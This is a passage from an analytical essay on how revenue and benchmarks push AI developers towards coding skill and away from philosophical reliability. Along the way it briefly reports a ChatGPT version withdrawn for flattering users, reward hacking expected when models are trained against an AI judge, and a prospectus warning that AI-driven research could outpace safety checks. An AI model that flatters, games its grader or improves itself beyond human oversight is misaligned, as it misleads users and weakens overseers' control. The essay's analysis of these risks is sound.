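Part of the gap comes from how Anthropic charges. Many customers pay for every token that a model reads or writes. An answer to the ethics board might run to 1,000 tokens. A coding agent, a model that works on its own with software tools, edits and tests until the code works, and can use five million tokens in an afternoon. At an assumed flat price of $5 per million tokens, the answer about pigs costs half a cent and the afternoon of coding costs $25. So a developer that charges by the token earns most from tasks that keep an agent busy for hours, and those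 tend to be tasks where the agent can check its progress. Few people would leave an agent working all afternoon on the moral standing of pigs, because it would have no way to tell when it was done.

Anthropic sells Claude in three main forms. Companies use the Claude Platform to build their own tools on its models, programmers use Claude Code, and office workers use Claude Cowork, which carries out tasks in their files and applications. Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview in January 2026. In its prospectus, the company reports that people adopted Cowork faster than Claude Code at the same stage, so demand outside programming is growing.

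Lorica doubts that office work will grow in the same way. He calls coding an expansive activity, because companies that can produce software more cheaply may simply order more of it. If the price of a feature halves and a company orders three times as many, it spends 50% more. An insurer that processes claims in half the time doesn't get twice as many claims, so its processing bill falls, and some of the savings may never reach the AI company. Lorica adds that software developers have been unusually keen early customers, and that early customers are often a misleading guide to the later market. If he is right, Anthropic's current revenue overstates how much the rest of the economy will eventually pay, but current revenue still determines what the next model is trained on.

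### How much of the revenue is coding

The available figures don't establish what share of this money comes from coding, but the best starting point is Claude Code. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Claude Code's annualised revenue, meaning recent sales projected over a year, passed $2.5 billion less than a year after its general release. That is about $625 million a quarter. At that rate, Claude Code would have supplied around 13% of Anthropic's revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

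This estimate is rough, since the two figures may not cover quite the same weeks. It is almost certainly too low as a measure of coding because it omits companies that buy access to Claude through the Platform to write software or to build coding tools they sell. When Anthropic raised $30 billion early in 2026, it reported that business subscriptions to Claude Code had quadrupled since the start of the year and that businesses accounted for more than half of the product's revenue.

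Investors and the firms that serve them report larger numbers. PitchBook (2026), which sells research to investors, credits Claude Code with 54% of enterprise coding. *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, gives Anthropic the same percentage and estimates that coding took $4.0 billion, or 55%, of what companies spent that year on AI tools for particular departments. Menlo owns a stake in Anthropic and benefits when both percentages look high, which is a reason to discount them somewhat. The 54% is Anthropic's share of the market for coding tools, while the 55% is coding's share of departmental AI spending across all suppliers. Neither measures how much of Anthropic's revenue comes from coding.

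The prospectus deserves more trust, because a company that misstates its accounts in one is legally liable to the people who buy its shares. But this liability makes the totals more reliable than the company's interpretation of them. A company that wants investors to see all office work as its future market has some reason to play down its dependence on programmers.

OpenAI's revenue mix is harder to see because it has not gone public and so has not had to publish accounts of this kind. When it announced a funding round in March 2026, it said business customers provided more than 40% of its revenue and forecast that they would catch up with consumers by the end of the year. These figures don't separate code from other business use, but they suggest that even the developer with the largest consumer audience expected much of its growth to come from employers.

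Customers switch models quickly. Lorica reports that models Anthropic had released in the six months before September accounted for more than 80% of its third-quarter revenue, so a developer that releases one weak generation of models can lose most of its business to a rival within months. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, blames part of the slower third quarter on users' dislike of several Claude Opus models at a time when OpenAI's Astra was impressive. The Information's *Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic's Claude* describes two of Anthropic's biggest corporate customers trying to cut their employees' use of Claude. A developer in this position will spend its next month on the skills these customers would miss first.

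They would miss trustworthiness, among other things. In its prospectus, Anthropic says businesses choose Claude partly for its written rules about safety and honesty. If this is right, companies already pay for part of what makes a model reliable on philosophical questions, because a model that admits doubt about an invoice may be more inclined to admit doubt about ethics. But the claim is a sales pitch, and employers eventually discover most of the failures Anthropic warns customers about, such as confident wrong answers. Someone finds an invented invoice when the supplier asks for payment, which gives the company a reason to pay for a model that makes fewer such errors. The company has no similar way to discover a bad argument about what it owes the supplier's workers, so it lacks the same reason to pay for better ones.

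### What scientific agents earn

Scientific work is harder to verify than coding but easier than philosophy, because its results can eventually be tested against nature, though this may take years. Anthropic lists scientific discovery among the newer uses of its coding ability, along with finance, sales and cybersecurity. Its prospectus gives the example of NASA using Claude Code to plan a drive by the Perseverance rover on Mars. Rijo remarks that this use isn't commercial at all, so the example's value to Anthropic presumably lies in impressing paying customers.

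In November 2025 the start-up Edison Scientific began selling Kosmos, a research agent that reads papers and analyses data for up to twelve hours, at $200 a run. That is a high price for a single request to an AI system but small compared with a scientist's salary. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) had independent scientists check statements from the agent's reports, and the scientists judged 79.4% of them accurate. Accuracy was highest, at about 85%, for statements that came straight from data analysis, and lowest, at about 58%, for those that interpreted several findings together. Buyers can check the analysis by repeating it, but they will probably have the most trouble with the interpretation, which is closest to open-ended judgment.

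Scientists have budgets for AI tools, and a drug company can calculate how much it saved by avoiding a failed experiment. It is hard to think of anyone who could calculate the monetary value of a better argument about personal identity, though the question of who might pay for one needs fuller discussion later.

### Coding also speeds up AI research

Coding has a second commercial value, because AI developers are themselves software companies. When Anthropic makes Claude better at programming, customers pay more for it, and Anthropic's own staff can also build the next Claude faster:

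value of an improvement = extra spending by customers + gain to the developer's own research

An AI company can benefit from a model's skill by selling it to customers and by using it in its own work. For most skills, the benefit to its own work is small. A model that writes better sales emails may help Anthropic's sales staff, but it won't shorten the next training run. For coding, the company's own use may be worth more than the sales, and that benefit would remain even if competition drove the price of coding tools to almost nothing.

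Between January and September 2026, the value of Anthropic's internal Claude use, at the prices it charges customers, rose more than 250-fold. In April, the monthly value passed what the company spent on its staff, excluding pay in shares. Neely (2026), in *AI spend behaves like payroll (Anthropic)*, warns that Anthropic doesn't pay itself retail prices, so its actual costs were lower. Still, Anthropic chose to give its own staff a very large amount of scarce computing power that it could have sold to customers.

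Claude now writes 90% of its own code, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026), and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much progress, because a model can write a long program where a short one would do, and someone then has to maintain it. The figure in KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* is vaguer but more informative, since leading the work on a new model includes deciding what to try.

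Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to "close the loop", meaning to have AI systems build their successors. By his account, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. In that case, Anthropic expects its competitive position to depend on its models' coding skill as well as on coding sales, and even strong consumer enthusiasm for a model's views on ethics would not displace that priority.

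A week after the prospectus, Anthropic added a warning about this plan in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the warning in *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026). Anthropic says that using AI in research may improve its models faster than it can develop and check safeguards for them, and that it has already failed once to notice promptly that its research had sped up a great deal. It expects it may soon reach the point where AI is dramatically accelerating progress, as its safety policy defines this, though it believes no existing model has met that definition. It also says it doesn't intend to let Claude design new models without effective human oversight.

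Anthropic's prospectus warns that its product may soon improve itself and that the company may fail to notice the acceleration. The first warning could be partly advertising, a possibility 凤凰网 also raises, because it flatters the product. The second is unflattering and closely fits the neglect argument, since it describes a company whose ability to build models is growing faster than its ability to judge them.

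The best reason to think that the research motive might eventually favour judgment as well as code is that somebody still has to judge what AI agents produce. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive AI agents worked six times as many hours as employees. Even staff in non-technical jobs would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Hiring managers at Anthropic have responded by looking more for autonomy and judgment and less for technical expertise. So the company has begun to run short of judgment and for now hires people to supply it, which means a model that could supply it instead would be very valuable to Anthropic.

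These managers mostly want judgment about which experiment to run, which contract to sign or which of an agent's results to distrust, and the company finds out within weeks or months whether the person got it right. Someone could be excellent at all of this and have nothing sensible to say about moral standing. Training models for research judgment will make them better philosophers only if the skill carries over to philosophical questions.

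Another source of demand for AI that helps build AI is distillation, in which a company asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Between 5% and 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or around $2 billion, came from customers who broke its rules, and Fried reports that some outside experts attribute much of this to distillation. A company that distills a model pays for the skills it thinks will sell, so it passes the same priorities on to its own model.

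### People use chatbots mostly for other things

The revenue figures are a misleading guide to what people ask AI systems. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) studied a sample of more than a million conversations from OpenAI's consumer accounts between May 2024 and mid-2025. They classified the messages with an automated system so that no researcher had to read them. Only 4.2% of messages were about computer programming. Practical guidance, which includes teaching, how-to advice and health or fitness advice, made up about 29%. Writing and looking for information each made up about 24%. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to 73% of the total over the year to June 2025.

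Writing was the most common use at work, at about 40% of work-related messages, and most of these requests asked ChatGPT to change text that people had already written. Conversations about relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of all messages. People were sending about 18 billion messages a week by then, so more than 300 million a week were on subjects where philosophical reliability would matter. The practical guidance category probably includes more of these questions, since someone asking how to care for an elderly parent is often also asking how much they owe the parent.

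The study leaves out business accounts and companies that use OpenAI's models through their own software, where much of the programming happens. Technical help fell from 12% of consumer messages to 5% in a year, which the study suggests may be because programmers were moving to such tools. By contrast, Anthropic's *Economic Index* report of September 2025 classed 36% of conversations in the Claude app as computing and mathematical work, along with 44% of the traffic from businesses that connect to its models directly. These numbers are all more than a year old, and agents that do hours of work at a time were much less common then. Message counts can also understate programming, since one request to an agent may start a day's work.

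What people use AI for doesn't match what they pay for, because most people who ask for advice pay nothing or a flat monthly fee, and most would pay the same fee if the advice got better. Employers have more reason to pay for improvements. Suppose a company pays a programmer $15,000 a month and $500 for a coding agent, and a new model saves the programmer another 5% of the month. That time is worth $750, so the company could pay double for the agent and still come out ahead. Suppose the same model also gives the programmer's father better advice about whether to report a neighbour for neglecting a dog. He might value that highly if he knew about it, but he has a $20 subscription and would pay $20 for the old advice too.

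The father can also ask a friend, a priest or another chatbot. Several of these are free and sound about as wise. He would have no reason to switch unless he could see that one adviser was better, which is itself hard to judge.

Heavy use has some commercial value. A large audience builds a brand, and some of the father's colleagues will choose the chatbot they already use at home when their employer asks what to buy. Developers can also show advertisements to free users, and OpenAI began testing this in ChatGPT in early 2026. Advertising might give a developer a reason to improve its advice, but it rewards advice that people enjoy coming back to. If a philosophically reliable answer is that the father's question is harder than he thinks and that he may have behaved badly, the developer would probably make more money from a different answer.

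### OpenAI's neglect of writing in GPT-5.2

AI developers rarely say publicly which skills they have sacrificed for others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did so in January 2026 at a live question-and-answer session with people who build products on the company's models. One of them complained that OpenAI's recent models wrote clumsy, hard-to-read prose, worse than that of GPT-4.5, a model released in February 2025 that many users had liked for its writing.

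Altman agreed that OpenAI had "screwed that up". The company had put most of its effort on GPT-5.2, its latest model, into reasoning, coding and engineering. He thought this was justified, but OpenAI had limited bandwidth and sometimes neglected one thing when it concentrated on another. He promised that later models in the GPT-5 series would write better than GPT-4.5 had. He also expected future models to be general-purpose, and thought even a coding model should write well because it has to explain itself clearly to users.

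"Bandwidth" probably means researchers' attention, computing time and the room in a single training run for competing objectives, not just money, since the company raises tens of billions of dollars. Paying for a neglected skill may therefore not be enough to get it improved. If someone offered OpenAI a few million dollars to improve its models' philosophy, that work would compete with coding for the same few people and machines, and might lose even if OpenAI wanted the money.

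Besides Altman's account, model size could explain the difference in writing quality. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model when it was released, and it was expensive to run. A model trained on more text in pretraining may simply write better. In that case, GPT-5.2 wrote worse because it was built to be cheaper, and better priorities in post-training would have closed only part of the gap. Still, Altman had no obvious reason to invent a story that blamed his own company, and deciding how large a model to build also involves deciding which customers to please.

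It is easy to check whether the models that followed GPT-5.2 got better at coding, but harder to check whether Altman kept his promise about writing. Rankings of models' prose depend on readers' votes or the opinions of other models, and people who agree that GPT-4.5 wrote well may disagree about what made its writing good. If Altman is right that general models will win, this difficulty may matter less than it seems, since each new generation would improve at neglected skills too.

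The case suggests that heavy use does not reliably protect a skill. Writing was one of the most common uses of ChatGPT, and the most common at work, where employers pay. It still got lower priority than coding and reasoning in at least one model, which left users with worse writing than they had a year earlier. Skills with fewer users and no paying customers have even less protection.

But writing is only a partial stand-in for philosophy, because readers can notice bad prose without training, and people who build products on a model hear about it quickly from their users. The complaint reached Altman within about seven weeks of GPT-5.2's release, and he answered it with a promise. Suppose the same model had instead become worse at noticing when an argument about animal experiments uses "harm" in two senses. Its essays would have read as smoothly as before, the ethics board would still have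 approved or rejected its study, and nobody at the session would have known to ask about the decline.

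## Benchmarks and competition between developers

A benchmark is in effect an exam with a fixed marking scheme. Someone might have noticed a decline like that if a benchmark had measured it and developers had cared about the result. According to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a research community usually adopts a benchmark as a shared way to compare models. AI companies use benchmarks to measure progress, advertise new models and decide what to train next.

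### Scores as measurements and as advertising

Epoch AI uses benchmarks mainly for measurement. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines each model's scores on many tests into a single number, so that researchers can follow the field from 2023 onwards. Epoch has no model to sell, and it runs some of the tests itself because, it says, developers may publish only their best results.

Developers have a commercial interest in the benchmark results they publish. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026, it published a table of 14 benchmarks. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, counted 15 lines of scores and found one of the two new models ahead on 13 of them. Vonk (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*, noted that Anthropic had done all the measuring and that seven rows had a dash in place of OpenAI's or Google's score.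 In the cybersecurity and biology rows, the Fable column showed results for Mythos, which is the same model with looser safeguards and is open only to vetted users. The scores may all be accurate, but Anthropic chose the rows, and a company is unlikely to choose ones that make its product look bad.

Outside testers can also play a part in a model's launch. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and ranks models, helped Anthropic evaluate Claude Fable 5.1 before its release and then announced that the model had the highest score the company had ever measured.

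### How a score becomes a target

Benchmarks are cheap enough to run throughout a model's development. Suppose a team's unfinished model fixes 60% of the bugs in a public coding benchmark, and a rival has just announced 70%. The team reads through the failures and finds that many involve large projects with unusual installation steps. It buys a few thousand training tasks with those features, trains on them and tests again. It then releases whichever candidate version of the model scores best. The team has not trained on the benchmark's own bugs, but it has used the benchmark to choose both its training tasks and the version the public gets.

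The training tasks often follow the exam's format closely. The SWE-rebench tasks described earlier, for example, have the same form as those in SWE-bench.

A benchmark has more of this influence once several companies report it. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) counted a benchmark as important if at least two of five developers had cited it in their release reports. A developer that leaves out a test its rivals report invites questions about why. Competition on these tests is also fast. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) found that, across eight leading developers and 24 benchmarks, a developer typically beat its own best score about every three months.

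According to *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, Altman declared a "code red" on December 1, 2025, soon after Google released Gemini 3, and told staff to work on the models and delay plans for advertising. Within weeks, OpenAI released GPT-5.2, which Altman later admitted wrote badly. It tied with Gemini 3 Pro on Artificial Analysis's index and led on a mathematics competition and on abstract visual puzzles, but none of these results measured the quality of its prose. The code red can't explain much of this by itself, since OpenAI must have done most of the training before December, and its executives deny that they rushed the model. It does show which comparisons worried the company.

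Training towards a test usually improves both the score and the skill, but not equally. Epoch AI acknowledges that its index may overestimate models whose developers optimise for particular benchmarks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on some of Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of employees, including the two at the top of its index. Index makers guard against such optimisation partly by keeping questions secret. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a private set of 657 office tasks and another of 40 physics problems.

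Some evidence also suggests that scores matter less than they used to. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the best models had become so similar that developers were competing more on cost, reliability and usefulness. Anthropic recommends the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most coding and office work, although Fable 5.2 beats it on nearly every benchmark in the launch table. A high score probably helps a company's reputation more than any particular sale, but a company with trillion-dollar ambitions will still work hard for that reputation.

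### Which questions get written

The makers of a benchmark favour some subjects when they decide which questions to accept. In 2025, for example, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI published Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of academic knowledge. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, competing for a share of $500,000 in prizes. In the paper that introduced the exam, Long Phan and colleagues required every question to be precise, unambiguous, solvable and hard to look up. Answers had to be multiple-choice or short enough for a computer to check. The rules prohibited open-ended questions and subjective interpretations.

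Leading models had to fail a question before it reached the human reviewers. The organisers could apply this filter only if they knew the right answer, so it would have excluded most philosophical questions even without the ban.

The final version of Humanity's Last Exam had 2,500 questions. Mathematics made up 41% of them, biology and medicine 11%, computer science and AI 10%, physics 9%, chemistry 7%, and engineering 4%. The humanities and social sciences together made up 9%, and other subjects the remaining 9%. Philosophy questions were allowed only if their answers could be checked. An expert could ask which relation Derek Parfit thought mattered more than identity, because anyone can look up what he wrote, but not whether the traveller in his teletransporter case survives the trip to Mars. A model may therefore answer a question about Parfit's view correctly without being able to judge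 whether he was right.

An older test, MMLU, shows what question writers do to make ethics checkable. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published it in 2020, with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. About one question in nine concerns philosophy or morality. Most of these present two short stories and ask which narrator did something clearly wrong by ordinary American moral standards of 2020. The writers chose clear cases and specified whose standards applied so that each question would have an answer. They had to leave out cases like the pig experiment, where people disagree.

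The same thing happens in a benchmark about philosophy. DTBench tests decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, especially in situations like Newcomb's problem. There, a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. Philosophers have disagreed for more than fifty years about whether to take both. DTBench has 537 questions. According to Epoch AI, 407 have objectively correct answers and count towards the score. The other 130 ask what the model would recommend in cases such as Newcomb's problem, and they don't count. This is a sensible way to grade, but it means the score doesn't cover the question philosophers disagree about.

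### A count of the main indexes

Two widely followed indexes show how often tests of philosophy get included. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* listed 59 components in September 2026, and Artificial Analysis's main index has nine. Some tests combine methods, so sorting them takes some judgment and the figures for Epoch are approximate.

| How the test assigns a score | Epoch's index | Artificial Analysis's index |
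|---|---|---|
| Fixed answer, automatic test or measured result | About 50 | 6, with 65% of the weight |
| Rubric, sometimes combined with tests | About 6 | 2, with 20% |
| Judges compare or accept finished work | 2 | 1, with 15% |
| Agreement with experts' ratings | 1 | 0 |

About 23 of Epoch's 59 components test mathematics, programming, computer security or computer use. Most of the others test general knowledge, science, puzzles, games, everyday reasoning or office work, and one tests creative writing. Two components, DTBench and the argument-judging test LMCA, directly concern philosophy. MMLU includes questions on morality, but no component is mainly about ethics. Neither index includes MoReBench, a test of moral reasoning, or TASTE, a test of judging research proposals in AI safety.

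Artificial Analysis weights coding, science, office work and general ability at 25% each. Philosophy has no component of its own and counts only through broader tests, such as HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up selection of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which has 10% of the weight. If HLE-Diamond kept the original exam's 9% share for the humanities and social sciences, those questions are worth 0.9 points out of 100. A model that went from getting half of them right to all of them would gain 0.45 points, while the same improvement on the two coding tests would gain 12.5. For comparison, Fable 5.1 led the next model by three points in September.

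One part of this index, AA-Omniscience, does reward something close to philosophical reliability. It has 3,000 factual questions, and 5% of the index depends on how rarely a model answers them wrongly instead of declining to answer. This penalizes wrong guesses, which corrects the problem with automatic graders described earlier, but so far only for facts that someone can look up.

Developers' launch tables look much the same. The rows that Franzen and Vonk describe in Anthropic's newer table cover coding, business software, freelance jobs, office projects, robotics, cybersecurity and protein design. Anthropic's earlier table for Fable 5, as CodingFleet copied it, gave two of ten rows to Humanity's Last Exam and most of the others to coding, computer use and professional work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement leads with scores of 98% on the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark, 99.9%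 on a set of puzzles and 100% on a test of exploiting software flaws. In Anthropic's newer table, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first only on business automation.

Philosophy and ethics appeared indirectly in some launches, through MMLU. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) checked 11 releases between April 2025 and March 2026 for a sample of 56 benchmarks. Eight reported MMLU or a version of it, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But companies normally report only a total MMLU score, so readers can't tell how the model did on the moral questions.

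Public tables are also incomplete evidence of what developers work on, because developers have private tests. *Epoch AI*, an online note, summarises a technical report in which Anthropic describes its own version of Epoch's index, built from hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Some of these may well test ethical judgment. Anthropic trained Claude on conversations about ethical dilemmas and measured the effect, a result that would not have appeared in a launch table. Public tables do show which skills a company expects its customers and investors to notice.

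### Expert comparisons and user votes

Benchmark makers can score open-ended work by paying people to judge it. The best-known example is GDPval, which OpenAI published in 2025. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Instead of using an answer key, other professionals in the same occupation compared a model's result with a human expert's, without knowing which was which, and said which they preferred. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons.

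Philosophers could compare essays in the same way, but GDPval doesn't include them because of how OpenAI chose the occupations. OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of American GDP, then picked the occupations in each sector that had the highest total earnings and were done mostly on computers. The resulting 44 occupations include lawyers, nurses and social workers, who do face ethical questions. Education was too small a sector to qualify, so there are no teachers or professors of any subject.

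Some newer benchmarks are tied even more closely to commercial value. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval for choosing occupations by share of GDP, arguing that many ordinary tasks can't justify the price of the best models. Their benchmark drops government and real estate and covers 11 fields where they expect AI to matter most, including chip design, quantitative trading and AI development. Commercial interest also affects who writes the tests. Three companies each wrote one of the nine components in Artificial Analysis's index: Zapier, which sells office automation; Cognition, which sells a coding agent; and Surge AI, which sells training data. These companies know their fields well and gain when models get better at them, while philosophy has no equivalent industry to write tests for it.

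Human comparison also has a weakness, because judges respond to presentation. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4.1 did well on GDPval partly because of its formatting and layout, while GPT-5 was more accurate. Artificial Analysis runs its own version with AI models as judges, and dropped it from the main index in 2026. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the weaker Opus 5.5 still beats Fable 5.2 on that version and on one other ranking, both of which use judges to evaluate finished work. Either the judges detect a quality that automatic tests miss, or they like Opus's style.

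Ranking by public vote makes the problem worse. On Chatbot Arena, a website that researchers at Berkeley started in 2023, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site converts the votes into ratings on a scale borrowed from chess:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

On the Arena's rating scale, a 15-point lead means winning about 52 votes in 100, and a 100-point lead about 64. Users can ask any question, including ones about the moral standing of pigs, so in principle the Arena covers philosophy better than any exam.

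In April 2025 Meta announced its Llama 4 models and advertised second place on the Arena. Meta had earned that place with an experimental version that it had tuned for conversation, not the version people could download. The Arena's operators published some of the experimental version's answers, which were long, chatty and full of emojis. The downloadable version later came 32nd.

The same month, Shivalika Singh and colleagues showed in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the Arena before the launch. A company that does this and publishes only the best result gets a higher rating even if all the versions are equally good, because each rating includes some luck. The highest of 27 ratings will on average be about two standard deviations above the true value. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the company gains about 20. The Arena's operators disputed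 parts of the paper and have since adjusted their rankings for the length and formatting of answers.

Even after those adjustments remove the emojis, a member of the ethics board with a few minutes to compare two answers about the pig experiment may well vote for the one that agrees with the hospital. The answer that points out a flaw in the board's own principle is harder to follow and less pleasant to read. This was a realistic concern, since OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that spring for flattering users.

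### Would a philosophy benchmark help?

If developers chase benchmark scores, one remedy is to create a benchmark for philosophy. A small group at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, has tried this with researchers at Anthropic. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) say they want AI to help with questions about AI risk that nobody can settle by experiment. Their index combines three tests, each of which handles the lack of an answer key differently.

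LMCA has 60% of the weight. It contains 560 short texts that each defend a position, on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety, with 1,461 arguments against them. An expert rates how central, correct, clear and strong each argument is and gives it an overall score. The model rates the same arguments, and its score depends on how closely its ratings match the expert's, so scoring it doesn't require knowing whether the original position is true.

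ACCoRD accounts for 20% and tests consistency. If one copy of a model puts the probability that pigs can suffer at 80%, and another puts the probability that pigs can suffer and have moral standing at 85%, at least one of them must be wrong, because two things can't be more likely together than either is alone. DTBench accounts for the remaining 20%.

In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on the index. Cooper and colleagues estimate that a perfect model would get about 91, because the human ratings are too noisy to match exactly. Scores had risen steadily since late 2024. Most of that rise came before the index existed, so philosophical ability was evidently improving without a public target. Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash were their companies' leading models on many other benchmarks but not on this one, so a developer that looked only at the usual tests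 could have picked a model that was worse at philosophy.

A respected benchmark could therefore change some decisions with little extra work, such as which of several finished versions to release. It could also supply training data. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports an experiment in which researchers trained a small open model on LMCA's expert ratings. Before training, the model gave very high marks to 29% of the worst arguments by other AI models, compared with 10% of the worst human ones. After training, it gave such marks to none of them. Training also closed about half the gap between this model and the much larger Claude Opus 4.8, and the improvement held when the researchers reworded the arguments. Such a large gain from a few hundred examples suggests that the current weakness is partly due to lack of effort.

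The obvious next step is to train other models with such a judge as the grader, and the researchers expect reward hacking to be a major challenge in doing so. The judge learned mostly to spot bad arguments, and its standard for good ones comes largely from Emery Cooper, who rated all but 16 of the arguments in LMCA. Other experts agreed with Cooper fairly well on the arguments they also rated, but the raters discussed large disagreements and revised their scores afterwards. People in the same small field may also share a bias that training would exploit. For instance, a model might learn to write objections in the style that this group of researchers admires.

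Even without such pressure, a careful test can measure the wrong thing. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) gave 12 leading models a moral principle and asked them to reason from it to a verdict. They then needed a second round of experiments to find out whether the scores reflected the models' reasoning or the required answer format.

Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful about human graders, arguing that people can recognise better philosophy than they can produce. Few philosophers could write like Parfit, but most can tell that he was very good. Bentham's Bulldog proposes an "escalating ladder" in which philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusions. Developers would use the grades to improve the systems, and the improved systems would grade the next generation. The proposal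 only works if each grader can judge work slightly better than its own, and Bentham's Bulldog admits that this might fail at some level. A perfect Kantian and a perfect utilitarian might also reason equally well, in which case the systems' reasoning could keep improving without settling which theory is right.

The same essay describes an idea from the researcher Carl Shulman that avoids philosophical graders. Developers would train several AI systems with different habits of reasoning, for instance giving more or less weight to intuition, and see which did best on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts. They would then trust the best system's views on philosophy. This would be much harder to game, but it assumes that the habits that make a good forecaster also make a good moral philosopher.

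A philosophy benchmark seems worth having on balance, mostly because it would expose bad arguments that current tests ignore. Its influence would depend partly on whether anyone outside the field looked at it. Epoch has added DTBench and LMCA to its index, but two components out of 59 barely change a model's overall score, and developers are unlikely to reorganise their training for them. If one did, philosophers who had not taken part in the ratings could check the result by comparing the model's essays from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Mahmoud and colleagues found a problem with their medical model this way, when judges without the rubric preferred the version from before training.

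## How paying for measured work draws effort from unmeasured work

Sales and benchmarks both reward developers for skills that are easy to check. This could either reduce or increase the attention they give to skills that are harder to check, such as philosophy. A developer that earns more from coding might move people from other work to coding, or it might grow so fast that it hires more philosophers too. Economists studied a similar question long before language models existed, using schoolteachers and builders as examples.

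### Teachers and builders

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) opens with a dispute over whether schools should pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. The usual economic models couldn't represent the opponents' worry because those models gave each worker a single task, so a bonus could only change how hard the worker tried. Holmstrom and Milgrom gave the worker several tasks that compete for the same hours, so a bonus for one task also changes how the worker divides the day.

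The owner of a house being remodelled can easily check whether the builder finishes on time, but can't measure attention to detail or helpful advice. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that if a job done without any of that care is worthless, the owner should pay a flat fee with no bonus for punctuality, because even a small bonus would draw all of the builder's effort towards speed. The proof assumes that people do a certain amount of good work without a bonus, and that they mind only the total hours they work, not how those hours are split between tasks.

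Employers seem to behave roughly as the theory predicts. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics companies, which tended to use their own sales staff instead of independent agents where individual sales were hard to measure. The difficulty of measuring sales predicted this choice better than any other factor the researchers examined. In 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave pupils answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating, which an AI researcher would call reward hacking.

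An employer can weaken the bonus, but can also assign measured and unmeasured work to different people. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* gives the example of one teacher who earns bonuses for mathematics scores while another mentors pupils on a salary.

Neither remedy is easy to apply to AI. The reward for coding is the total that thousands of companies pay for it, and none of them has a reason to pay less in order to encourage work on philosophy. A developer can split the work by hiring philosophers, as Anthropic has. But the coding team and the philosophers are improving the same model, so they still compete for computing power and influence over its training.

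### A developer with two kinds of work

A small version of the model is enough to describe a developer. Let x be its effort on skills the market can measure, mainly coding, and y its effort on skills the market can't measure, such as philosophical reliability. The market pays an amount a for each unit of x. Nobody pays for y, but the developer cares about it to some degree, perhaps out of conscience or curiosity, and b is what a unit of y is worth to the developer. It chooses x and y to maximise:

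a·x + b·y − (x²/2 + y²/2 + g·x·y)

The part in brackets is the cost. The squared terms make each extra unit of effort more expensive than the last, since a developer uses its most suitable people and machines first. The number g, which lies between −1 and 1, measures how much one kind of effort raises the cost of the other. If g is positive, work on coding makes work on philosophy more expensive because both need the same researchers and computers. If g is negative, each makes the other cheaper, which could happen if learning to find bugs in programs makes a model easier to teach to find holes in arguments.

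At the best choice, one more unit of either kind of effort is worth exactly what it costs:

a = x + g·y

b = y + g·x

Solving these equations gives:

x = (a − g·b) / (1 − g²)

y = (b − g·a) / (1 − g²)

If the formula for y gives a negative number, the developer simply does no work on philosophy. The market's payment for coding appears in the formula for y even though nobody pays for y. With b fixed at 1, the results are:

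| g | Payment for coding (a) | Effort on coding (x) | Effort on philosophy (y) | Philosophy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
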